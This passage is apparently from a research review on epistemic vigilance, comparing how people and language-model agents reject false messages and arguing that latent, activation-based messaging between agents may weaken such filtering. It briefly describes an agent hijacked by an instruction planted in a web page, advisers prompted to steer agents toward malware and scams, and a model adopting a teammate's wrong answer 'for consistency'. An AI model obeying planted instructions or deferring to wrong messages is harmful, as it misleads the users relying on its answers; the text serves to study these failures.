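which is positive whenever more than 50 percent of messages are true.

| Share of messages that are true | Average gain, believing everything | Average gain, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.40 | −0.18 |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.18 |
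| 80% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The filter helps because it rejects a larger share of false messages than of true ones. A filter that let through 30 percent of both would leave the break-even point at 75 percent. Once more than about 95.5 percent of messages are true, however, the receiver does better without this filter, because the true messages it rejects would have helped more in total than the false ones would have hurt.

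### Understanding without believing

This kind of filter requires the receiver to understand a message before deciding whether to believe it. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu give the example of someone whose partner says that it is late for the babysitter. The listener understands this but may suspect that the partner is bored and wants to go home.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, base their theory on this distinction between comprehension and acceptance. A speaker wants the audience to understand and, as a result, to think or act in a certain way, but the audience can understand without doing so. They propose that epistemic vigilance, the assessment of what others say, starts at the same time as comprehension. To interpret a remark, a listener tentatively treats it as worth believing, but accepts it only if no reason for doubt turns up. Psychologists disagree about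 whether people briefly believe whatever they understand, but both sides agree that people can reject it afterward.

Vigilance toward the source concerns who is speaking. A good informant must be competent, meaning they have correct information, and benevolent, meaning they want to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a reliable guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

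Vigilance toward the content means judging what the speaker says. A listener will reject a plain contradiction even from a trusted friend, and will accept a clear proof even from a known liar. Most claims are less clear-cut, so the listener has to compare them with other beliefs. Comparing each claim with everything one knows would take far too long. Sperber and colleagues suggest that listeners check a claim only against the few beliefs they have already called to mind to understand it, which takes little effort but makes the check imperfect.

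The theory also distinguishes being told something from perceiving it. If someone believes Joan is in the garden and then hears her talking in the living room, they change their mind automatically. When someone else's claim conflicts with a belief, the listener has more options. They can dismiss the claim, as they would if a drunk reported a white elephant around the corner. They can give up the belief, as they might when a man who looks about 22 says he is 29. If they trust both the speaker and their own judgment, they have to decide which to trust less.

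Sperber's earlier article similarly contrasts bees with people. A worker bee that has found food dances to show the others where it is, which presumably leaves them in the same state as if they had found the food themselves. When Mary tells John there is beer in the refrigerator, John learns that Mary wants him to think so, but he can still doubt that there is any.

Even in language, some content can reach a listener without being presented as a claim. *Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul, 2021) discusses a reply to the news that John may become a branch manager: "Good idea! Especially now that he has stopped drinking." The speaker asserts that John doesn't drink now and takes for granted that he used to. Listeners tend to check what a speaker asserts, so they may accept the background assumption without checking it, unless it plainly conflicts with what they know. The form of a message can therefore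 affect how closely people check it, even when they hear every word.

### Why a wider channel doesn't make a biased sender credible

Economists have shown that the capacity of a channel, which supporters of latent messages stress, may matter very little when the sender and receiver want different things. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender sends a message about something only the sender knows, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sending a message carries no penalty in itself, and the receiver can't verify it.

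Suppose a manager has to decide how much of a budget to give a project. The project needs a share *m*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the project leader knows it. The manager wants to give exactly *m*, and the leader wants *m* + *b*, where *b* is the leader's bias. If the manager gives *y*, their losses are:

- manager: (*y* − *m*)²
- project leader: (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

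If the manager believed exact figures, the leader would add *b* to every request, so the manager can't trust exact figures. Crawford and Sobel prove that the leader can credibly report only which of several intervals *m* lies in. The manager then gives the midpoint of that interval.

For the leader to report honestly, a leader whose *m* falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must have no preference between the two reports. The leader's preferred amount must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to

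*N* *L* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *L* must be greater than zero, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1, which is the condition in Heller (2026), *Cheap talk and strategic communication*. With *b* = 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the leader has at most three distinct messages.

| Report | Project's true need | Manager gives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
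| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

These reports convey about 1.4 bits on average. Even if the leader sent a 65,536-bit activation instead of a word, the manager would learn no more about *m*. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing. With no bias, the leader can report the exact figure. Crawford and Sobel also show, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

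The limit applies only to claims the receiver can't check. The model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias, treats the message purely as evidence and chooses the action itself. A latent message might violate that last assumption by changing the state from which the receiver chooses. A biased sender would then not be restricted to what a skeptical receiver would believe. Extra capacity wouldn't make the sender more credible, but it could give the sender more ways to influence the receiver.

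### Do listeners or speakers keep communication honest?

In *The Evolution of Testimony*, Michaelian (2013) disputes that vigilance is what makes human communication reliable. He accepts that people watch for deception but denies that they are good at detecting it. In experiments, people correctly tell lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A filter with that accuracy, if it made both kinds of error equally often, would lower the break-even point in the payoff example only from 75 percent to about 72 percent. Michaelian adds that monitoring a speaker takes mental effort and can cause offense, so people have good reason not to do it constantly. In his view, they usually believe what they hear and become suspicious only when a speaker behaves oddly.

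Michaelian thinks communication works mainly because people rarely lie. Lying takes more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to suppress the truth, invent something consistent and watch how the listener reacts. Lying also makes most people feel bad, and liars may lose others' trust if they are found out later. These deterrents don't require listeners to spot a lie as they hear it.

Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of listeners' vigilance. Reboul takes the same view, describing vigilance as both removing false information and deterring people who might otherwise lie.

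Suppose a sender gains 2 when the receiver believes a lie and loses 1 in reputation when the receiver rejects it. If the receiver believes everything, each lie gains the sender 2. If the receiver uses a filter that lets through 30 percent of false messages, the sender's average gain from a lie is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so senders would mostly tell the truth. The receiver would still need the filter even when lies were rare, because senders would gain from lying again without it.

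A low rate of lying therefore fits both theories. The two sides also mean somewhat different things by vigilance. Michaelian means only detecting dishonesty as it happens, and he leaves open how well people judge competence. Sperber and colleagues include what listeners know about a speaker's record and whether a claim fits their other beliefs. The 54 percent figure comes mostly from judgments of strangers on video, so it is strong evidence that people can't detect lies from a speaker's manner but weaker evidence about the rest of Sperber and colleagues' theory.

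In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, Shieber accepts that people are selective about whom they believe, but argues that they don't reliably favor honest or competent people. He thinks their vigilance responds to other qualities and proposes calling it Machiavellian instead of epistemic. If he is right, people's filters may reject many messages but give little protection, because they let through true and false ones at similar rates.

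### An argument against latent messages

These theories suggest an argument against replacing words with internal states. It is an inference from research on people and from how latent messages work, and none of the authors above defends it.

1. A receiver that can't tell true messages from false ones benefits from messages only if enough of them are true.
2. To tell them apart, a receiver has to treat a message as a claim that might be false, and compare it with what it knows about the source and the subject.
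3. Words arrive as claims from a source.
4. A latent message arrives as part of the receiver's own state.
5. A receiver checks its own state less than it checks claims from others.
6. Therefore, a receiver will be worse at telling true from false when messages are latent than when they are in words.

Premise 1 follows from the arithmetic above, and premise 2 simplifies what Sperber and colleagues propose. For premise 3, *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a team that uses words puts the sender's text in the receiver's prompt. The prompt can also name the sender, although the model may ignore the name.

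Premise 4 is clearest when the message is a KV cache. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) writes the probability that a receiver produces an output *y* as

*p*(*y* | *X*, *C*)

where *X* is the receiver's own input and *C* is the sender's cache, translated if necessary. The receiver computes its answer from both, and *C* needs no label marking it as another agent's opinion. This is closer to the bee dance than to Mary telling John about the beer.

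Premise 5 is the weakest. It fits how people update their beliefs when they see or hear something for themselves. But in a separate article, Michaelian argues that people neither need nor have an effective filter for what others tell them, but do need and have one for information their own minds produce, as when someone wonders whether they locked the door or may only have imagined it. If he is right, a message that seems like the receiver's own thought could get more scrutiny than a message from someone else.

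It is also unclear how far a theory about human minds applies to models, which didn't evolve in an arms race with liars. Any tendency a model has to doubt a message comes from its training. Most of that training uses text, which includes many examples of people questioning each other, and developers may add examples of untrustworthy documents. This suggests a more modest version of premise 5, in which a model learns to check claims in words but may not apply what it learned to messages in another form. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether a model treats anything as its own.

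### Words become internal states too

A receiver also turns words into activations, keys and values, so the sender's text is part of its internal state by the time it writes an answer. On this view, there is no difference between premises 3 and 4.

The two cases still differ in which model computes those states. If a receiver's prompt begins with a warning that the next message comes from an unreliable agent, the warning can influence the keys and values the receiver computes for every word of the message. A sender computes the keys and values in its cache without seeing the warning, so the receiver can take the warning into account only later, when it attends to the cache. This might still work, so the objection shows that the difference is a matter of degree.

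The argument applies more to some designs than others. The links in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* turn the sender's activations into soft tokens, lists of numbers that go where word embeddings normally would. The receiver processes them through every layer, much as it processes words. Du and colleagues also put marker tokens around the message, which gives the receiver a chance to learn that everything between them comes from another agent. In Ramesh and Li's design, the sender's activation enters after the 26th layer, so only the last few layers process it at that position. Cache-to-Cache adds the sender's contribution to the receiver's keys and values, so the message has no position of its own that the receiver could treat as untrusted.

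### Copies of one model may share interests

Several copies of one model, working for one company on one task, have no obvious reason to mislead each other, so a filter might only hinder communication. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender that wants the same outcome as the receiver can report everything it knows. Krebs and Dawkins would expect signals between such cooperators to take little effort to send and to meet little resistance. They called these signals "conspiratorial whispers", and a latent message between copies resembles them because it needs no translation.

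Copies can still be wrong. Sperber and colleagues see honest mistakes as a lesser problem among people, because others are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. This is somewhat reassuring for a team of agents, but the receiver in the payoff example loses 3 from a false message whether the sender lied, misread a table or had an outdated document. Between different models, a faulty link can also turn a correct message into a false one.

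Copies of a model may also stop sharing interests during a task. If one copy reads a web page containing a planted instruction, it may start working toward the attacker's goal, including through the messages it sends, while the others continue with the original goal. *When Latent Agents Lie* studies a related case, in which each specialist has private evidence and some are malicious.

If people are reliable mainly because lying is tiring, unpleasant and bad for their reputation, as Michaelian's theory holds, there is no guarantee that an agent under an attacker's control has similar reasons to be honest. An operator could try to create such reasons by tracking each agent's record and removing agents that send false messages. But someone has to detect the false messages, which may be difficult when nobody can read them.

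### Designers could train receivers to judge latent messages

The strongest objection is that a receiver can learn to filter latent messages. Even if today's models have filters only for words, a designer could mark latent messages, include false ones in training and reward the receiver for rejecting them.

Latent messages might even help the receiver do this. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a sender's activations or cache may preserve competing hypotheses, conflicting evidence or doubt about which tool to use, and that much of this can disappear when the sender puts its message into words. A receiver that could read these signs of doubt might give less weight to an uncertain conclusion that was worded as if it were certain. This would help mostly with unintended errors, since an attacker who controls the sender's internal state could try to make a false message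 look confident.

Current training methods aren't designed for this. Du and colleagues reward their receiver when its predictions change in response to a different message, which teaches it to use a message's content but not to question it. In the systems that *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* describes, training changes only the links between agents, so the receiver itself can't learn to be more careful. With the payoffs above, a receiver would score better without the filter if more than 95.5 percent of its messages were true, so training on such a mix would also discourage it from developing one.

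This objection limits the conclusion to receivers without suitable training, which still includes existing designs. If such training works as well for latent messages as for words, the problem lies in how developers have built these systems, not in latent messages themselves.

### What the argument predicts

A test needs two measures. The correction rate is how often a receiver that would have been wrong on its own becomes right after a message from a sender that is right. The preservation rate is how often a receiver that would have been right on its own stays right after a message from a sender that is wrong. A receiver that adopts every message has a correction rate of 100 percent and a preservation rate of zero, and one that ignores every message has the reverse. A receiver that adopts whatever passes the filter in the payoff example has a correction rate of 90 percent and a preservation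 rate of 70 percent.

The main prediction is that, at equal correction rates, receivers will have lower preservation rates with latent messages than with words. Correction rates must be equal because a receiver with a lower preservation rate might just be making more use of every message, including the good ones.

A warning that the sender is unreliable, or contrary evidence in the receiver's own documents, should also protect the receiver less against a false latent message than against the same falsehood in words. The warning tests vigilance toward the source, and the evidence tests vigilance toward the content. Both gaps in protection should be smallest for soft tokens that are placed between markers and pass through every layer, and larger when the system merges the sender's contribution into the receiver's own activations or cache. If the gaps are the same for every type of latent message,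 premise 4 probably doesn't explain them.

Training models on a mixture of true and false latent messages should narrow the gap. If it removes the gap, that would favor the modest version of premise 5, in which models lack training on latent messages, over the version in which they trust anything in their own state.

A receiver can also appear vigilant because it isn't using the messages. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) warns that a latent channel may change a receiver's behavior even when the receiver doesn't use the information in the message, as seemed to happen when Cheng and colleagues swapped caches. Experimenters therefore need to show that a receiver follows correct latent messages before they count its resistance to false ones as evidence of a filter.

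## Experiments on how people accept and reject what they are told

The argument against latent messages depends on two assumptions: that people can understand a claim without believing it, and that they reject false claims more often than true ones. Psychologists have tested both. The best-known experiments interrupt people just as they learn that a statement is false.

### Interrupting people who are learning that something is false

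*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested two old accounts of belief. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether it is true. Spinoza thought that people believe an idea as soon as they understand it and need a second step to reject it.

Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. One librarian puts red tags on fiction and blue tags on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. Another tags only the fiction, which saves work but makes a new novel look like nonfiction until someone has read it. If something interrupts the tagging, only the second librarian will mistake untagged novels for nonfiction.

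In the first study, 35 female students at the University of Texas learned what they thought were words of Hopi, a Native American language. They read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button quickly. Afterward the students labeled each statement as true, false, seen without "true" or "false", or never seen.

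| | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements labeled true | 55% | 58% |
| False statements labeled false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements labeled true | 21% | 33% |
| True statements labeled false | 22% | 17% |

The interruption affected false statements much more than true ones, as Spinoza's account predicts. But each student saw only two interrupted false statements. If interruption had no effect, a rise as large as the one from 21 to 33 percent would still happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. Even after an interruption, the students didn't label most false statements true.

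The second study used faces instead of sentences. Eighteen women watched videos of smiling men and learned, before or after each face, whether the man was really happy. When interrupted, they correctly identified 35 percent of the false smiles, compared with 65 percent without an interruption, while their accuracy on genuine smiles hardly changed. The effect is therefore not limited to language. Learning in advance that a smile was false gave no protection, which suggests that warning a receiver may not protect it. But each woman saw only one interrupted false smile of each kind, too few to rule out a benefit.

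In the third study, 29 students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark. They then speed-read some statements about glarks and judged them about ten seconds later. They correctly rejected 83.1 percent of false statements they hadn't seen before and 75.5 percent of those they had just speed-read. Reading false statements without checking them made the students somewhat less likely to reject them later.

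These are memory tests, but *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) found that false information could also affect decisions. Participants read crime reports in which the text color showed which statements were false, then recommended a prison term. Distracted readers recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about 6 when they made it sound milder. *Belief*, a philosophical defense of Spinoza's account, emphasizes that people reason from information they accepted while distracted, which is hard to explain as guessing on a memory test.

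### Knowledge and relevance

The students knew nothing about the words in the Hopi statements, and as Sperber and colleagues point out, nothing follows from learning that a monishna is not a star. Someone who has to guess might as well guess that the statement is true, since somebody asserted it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) had participants read short descriptions of people and varied how much they could learn if a description was false. Learning that someone doesn't walk barefoot to work tells you almost nothing about them, but someone who isn't liberal may well be conservative. The study found Gilbert's pattern only for descriptions that told participants little if they were false.

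*You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) compared statements that people knew a lot or a little about. In the first experiment, 36 psychology students read true and false statements, each followed by a label, and a tone interrupted half of the trials. Some false statements contradicted firm knowledge ("Soft soap is edible"), while others were about things few people know ("Toothpaste contains sulfur"). When knowledge was weak, interruption lowered accuracy on false statements from 55 to 45 percent. When knowledge was strong, accuracy fell from 83 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowledge clearly raised accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that it made people immune to distraction.

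The second experiment removed the labels and used only statements on familiar subjects. Some of the 38 students had to remember whether each statement was true, and the rest only the statements themselves. Both groups later judged truth about equally well, and accuracy was 82 percent with or without the interruption. The students apparently checked whether the statements were true even when nobody had asked them to.

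The third experiment gives more direct evidence that this checking is automatic. Thirty-two students read sentences one word at a time and had to say whether a particular word was spelled correctly, regardless of whether the sentence was true. When the last word was spelled correctly, they took 893 milliseconds to say so if it made the sentence false and 744 if it made the sentence true. The true and false sentences contained equally related words, so word association probably doesn't explain the delay. Noticing the falsehood seems to have made it harder to answer "yes" to an unrelated question.

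### Memory or guessing?

Later experiments weakened Gilbert's interpretation further. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but mistook true statements for false ones more often when they were implausible. The result for implausible statements shouldn't occur if people simply believe whatever they understand.

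One explanation is that people who forget a label guess it from what they expect. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, separated memory from guessing in an experiment with 208 people, with the analysis fixed in advance. Participants read 60 claims about invented brands. For one group, 36 claims had a "true" badge and 12 a "false" badge, and for the other group these numbers were reversed. The remaining 12 had no badge. For a claim that a participant recognizes later, the model gives

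chance of a correct answer = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*

where *d* is the chance of remembering the badge and *g* is the chance of guessing it correctly otherwise. Their estimates imply the following figures:

| Most claims were | Badge on this claim | Remembered (*d*) | Guessed correctly if not remembered (*g*) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 62% | 38% | 76% |
| true | false | 66% | 19% | 73% |
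| false | true | 61% | 20% | 69% |
| false | false | 57% | 56% | 81% |

Within each group, memory for "true" and "false" badges didn't differ significantly. The 12-point gap in correct answers in the second group comes from guessing. Nadarevic and Bell didn't distract anyone, so they didn't test whether rejecting a claim takes more effort than accepting it. But their results show that the share of correct answers, which Gilbert and colleagues relied on, can differ even when memory doesn't.

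Gilbert and colleagues tried to rule out guessing. Their students called statements they had never seen false more often than true, and they didn't take longer to answer about interrupted statements. The first check doesn't cover students who remembered a statement but forgot whether it was labeled true or false, and response time is only an indirect sign of doubt. Overall, the evidence favors the view that people can hold a claim in mind without believing it. It also suggests that when people can't check a claim, they rely on how often such claims are true, which in most conversations leads them to believe it.

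### Children learn whom to trust

People can also judge a claim by its source, even at three or four years old. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) showed children of that age one adult who named familiar objects correctly and another who named them wrongly. The adults then gave conflicting names for new objects. Children who could consistently say which adult had been right or wrong preferred the accurate adult's names. The others showed no preference, so selective trust depended on tracking who had said what.

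Mascaro and Sperber (2009) studied vigilance toward deception in children of about three to six. Three-year-olds already favored what a kind speaker told them over what a mean speaker told them. Children didn't understand that what a liar said was false until about four. At around four they also began to take a speaker's intention to deceive into account, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these are separate abilities.

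Young children can also be gullible. Jaswal and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, hid a sticker from three-year-olds. An adult told some children the wrong location and marked the wrong location with an arrow for others. Both groups searched there at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard the claim kept believing it. For these children, words were harder to doubt than another kind of signal, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument against latent messages.

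### People are bad at spotting liars by their manner

Adults judge whether someone is lying only a little better than chance when they have only the person's behavior to go on. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges' average accuracy was the 54 percent mentioned earlier, but they correctly identified 61 percent of truths and only 47 percent of lies. With these unequal error rates, the break-even point in the payoff example is still about 72 percent.

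Michaelian points out that detecting lies face to face requires both visible cues and a listener who is sensitive to them. Research has found only a few weak cues, so even an attentive listener has little evidence of whether a speaker is lying.

Outside the laboratory, people can use evidence other than the speaker's behavior. *How People Really Detect Lies* (Park et al., 2002) asked 202 students to recall a time they had discovered a lie. Most had relied on what others told them, physical evidence or a confession, and often found out long afterward. Fewer than 2 percent had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. The students could only report lies they had discovered, so the study doesn't show how many lies succeed. It does suggest that a lasting record of what someone said, to compare with later evidence, is more useful for detecting lies than close observation of the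 speaker.

### Advisers with something to gain

People can allow for an adviser's known incentives more easily than they can read a face. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper mainly about vigilance in language models, people find scientific research less credible when they learn that it was privately funded. The paper also describes the model in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) as the best account so far of how people make such judgments. In that model, a listener reasons about why the adviser would give the advice, then decides how far to follow it.

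A made-up example shows how this works. Half of a shop's products are good. An assistant with nothing to gain recommends 90 percent of the good products and 10 percent of the bad ones, so a recommended product has a 90 percent chance of being good:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

An assistant on commission recommends 90 percent of the good products too, but also 70 percent of the bad ones. The chance that a recommended product is good falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56 percent. Both assistants can use the same words, so a customer who doesn't know who gave the recommendation, or what that person stood to gain, can't correct for the difference.

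Knowing the source matters most when the listener can't judge the content. *When does source information help?* (2020) describes an experiment in which people rated statements attributed to more or less competent sources. They believed the more competent sources more often, and the difference was much larger for uncertain statements than for clearly true or false ones.

People in experiments also often underuse helpful information from others, as Watson and Morgan note in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* In their online task, two players answered the same questions one after the other. When the players had an incentive to compete, dishonest advice did better and advice had less influence. Discounting advice raises the preservation rate, because it protects people who are already right, but it lowers the correction rate.

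Truthful statements that mislead are harder to guard against. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Checking the statement would confirm it. *Under the Influence* cites later work by Fang and colleagues in which listeners were not vigilant toward a kind of inference that depends on speaker and listener each reasoning about how the other will interpret a remark, and that speakers can exploit. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) reports related limits in a game where players guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. People normally learn a lot from few clues by assuming that someone chose them to be helpful, but this assumption can hurt them when the clues are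 random or deliberately misleading.

### Are people hard to fool?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. He cites research that found mass persuasion has small effects. In one analysis of 49 field experiments in American general elections, the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices was about zero. Nazi radio propaganda seems to have worked mainly where anti-Semitism was already strong, and may have backfired elsewhere.

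Mercier also argues that people hold many false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed a rumor that a child-abuse ring operated out of a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a gun to free the children, but hardly anyone else behaved as if the story were true. Mercier argues that such beliefs often bypass vigilance because little depends on them.

Gilbert expects an overloaded listener to believe more of what they are told, but Mercier expects a listener who can't check or reason to become more stubborn. He thinks these abilities evolved to let people accept more of what others say.

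Experiments on repeated statements count against the stronger versions of Mercier's case. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that people rated false statements as truer after reading them before, even when they knew the right answer. One of the statements was that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots. Richter and colleagues showed that people quickly notice when a statement conflicts with what they know, but people evidently don't always use that knowledge when the statement feels familiar. A small rise in truth ratings doesn't show that people would act on the statements, so these results limit Mercier's claim without refuting it.

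People also seem to be less cautious when advice is easy to get. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could either answer a question or say they didn't know. When they could ask an AI for advice, they almost stopped saying they didn't know, even though the advice could be wrong. When correct answers earned money, they asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still rarely said they didn't know.

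### What human filters need, and what this means for models

These experiments suggest that people filter what they are told best when they can compare a claim with what they already believe, can identify its source and have a reason to care whether it is true. One condition can partly make up for the lack of another. Someone who knows nothing about toothpaste can still ask whether a chemist wrote a statement about it. Prior knowledge can also make the source less important, since readers who know that soap isn't edible can reject the claim that it is, whoever makes it.

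A receiver that gets an unlabeled KV cache may be unable to identify the source. It is less clear whether the receiver gets a claim it can compare with what it knows. A cache can represent the claim that the highest point in Texas is 20,310 feet, and the receiver may know the correct height, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the conflict affects its answer. Training that rewards a model for rejecting falsehoods is probably the nearest equivalent to a person's reason to care whether a claim is true.

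The comparison with language models is limited. Many of the participants were students, and a tone that distracts a student has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A model could also recognize a false claim without the delay that Richter and colleagues measured, or recognize it and repeat it anyway. Most importantly, every participant saw or heard the message. No experimenter has put one person's unfinished thoughts directly into another person's mind, so these studies can't show whether a receiver checks its own internal state less carefully than it checks what others say.

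## Experiments on how language models judge messages in words

Replacing words with latent messages can remove a filter only if the receiving model filters words in the first place. Experiments show that models reject some bad messages in words, but not reliably. They take a speaker's motives into account in short, tidy problems but follow harmful advice in tasks closer to real work.

### Advice from people with something to gain

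Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave models tests designed for people. In one, Watson and Morgan's two-player task, players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contains. The second player sees either advice from the first player or the first player's real answer, obtained by spying. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their estimates further toward spied answers than toward advice, and further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing. But when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60 percent of the way toward the other player's number, compared with about 35 percent for people.

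In another test, the models read product recommendations from 16 speakers, who ranged from a stranger to a lover and earned between $0 and $1,000 for the recommendation. Each model rated the speaker's trustworthiness, the incentive and the product. Wu and colleagues used the first two ratings to predict the third, using the model of rational listening from *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. The correlation between predicted and actual product ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.79 to 0.88 for three other large models. It was lower for models trained to reason at length (0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1) and for small open models (0.29 to 0.61).

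The match nearly disappeared with 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, where no correlation exceeded 0.2. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. These correlations measure whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. A model that judged a product from the details in the transcript could score low without being gullible.

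### Following advice that they rate as harmful

*Under the Influence* tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks with a right answer. An agent had to find a safe download among websites that carried real malware, pick the best deal from online listings that included a real scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead the agent.

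| Task | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Code changes (10 tasks) | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Online shopping (10 tasks) | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Scores without advice didn't predict scores under malicious advice. Across the 18 model-task pairs, the correlation was 0.28, which could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 75 percent to zero on web navigation but only from 70 to 60 percent on code. But this is only weak evidence that vigilance is separate from general ability, because the six models' average scores without advice were all between 67 and 74 percent.

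The models often detected bad advice. Before acting, they rated the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

The researchers therefore built a system that makes the agent use these ratings. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice. Another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only when its trust in the adviser, λ, exceeds an estimate of its own ability, τ. Trust starts at 0.5. After one positive rating *v*, the paper's equations reduce to

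λ = 0.5 + *v*²/4

With τ at 0.7, the agent needs a rating above 0.89 before it follows advice that it disagrees with. This is close to ignoring the adviser, which is consistent with the agent's scores of 66.9 percent with malicious advice and 73.9 percent with helpful advice. With a simpler warning that the advice might be manipulative, the agent scored about 49 percent with malicious advice and 76 percent with helpful advice.

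An agent that ignored every adviser would score 71.2 percent in both cases. Based on these averages, ignoring advice works best when fewer than about 61 percent of advisers are honest, and the original agents do best when more than about 68 percent are. The new system scores highest only between those two levels, so it protects agents without making them much better at using advice.

### Wrong messages against good evidence

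*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the closest text equivalent of a handoff between agents. The receiver had a question and enough evidence to answer it, such as the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. It also saw either another model's reasoning and answer or a placeholder in the same position. The main sender was GPT-4o-mini, and the experiments tested five receivers on five sets of questions.

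The receivers could answer 2,667 items correctly without the message. With it, they got 297 of those (11.1 percent) wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5 to 32 percent, depending on the receiver and the questions. In 77 of 82 audited cases, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender, so the message had done more than confuse it.

The 11.1 percent understates the danger of a wrong message, because the sender was right about many of those items. A separate test used only questions that the sender had got wrong and the receiver could answer alone. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer on 17 of 64, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 10 of 64 and Kimi-K2.6 on 3 of 70, so their preservation rates were about 73, 84 and 96 percent.

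Messages also helped a lot. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 68.2 to 90.3 percent on the questions where the sender was right. Across all tests in which receivers had evidence, the help and the harm nearly canceled out.

Gong and colleagues then changed the messages to find out what the receivers were following. When they rewrote correct messages to reach a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell in all 11 combinations of receiver and question set they tried. Changing only the final answer and at most one sentence was enough to make GPT-4o-mini switch its answer on 12 of 48 MuSiQue questions, though similar edits had no clear effect on Kimi-K2.6 or on database queries.

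Some receivers cited the right evidence and still followed the message. When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6 reasoned step by step and then switched to a wrong answer, nearly all of their written reasoning cited the relevant passages. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 mostly wrote no reasoning in such cases, despite being prompted to. One question was which director is from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then gave that answer "for consistency". Gong and colleagues can't tell whether receivers discard their own reasoning in such cases or give the message too much weight.

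The prompts may have contributed, because for three of the five question sets they presented the sender's conclusion as an "Initial Answer" without mentioning another agent. The receiver could have taken it for its own draft. But the highest rates, 17 to 32 percent, came from database queries, where the prompt described the draft as another agent's work that might be wrong. The sender was wrong on 61 percent of those queries, more often than in the other tests.

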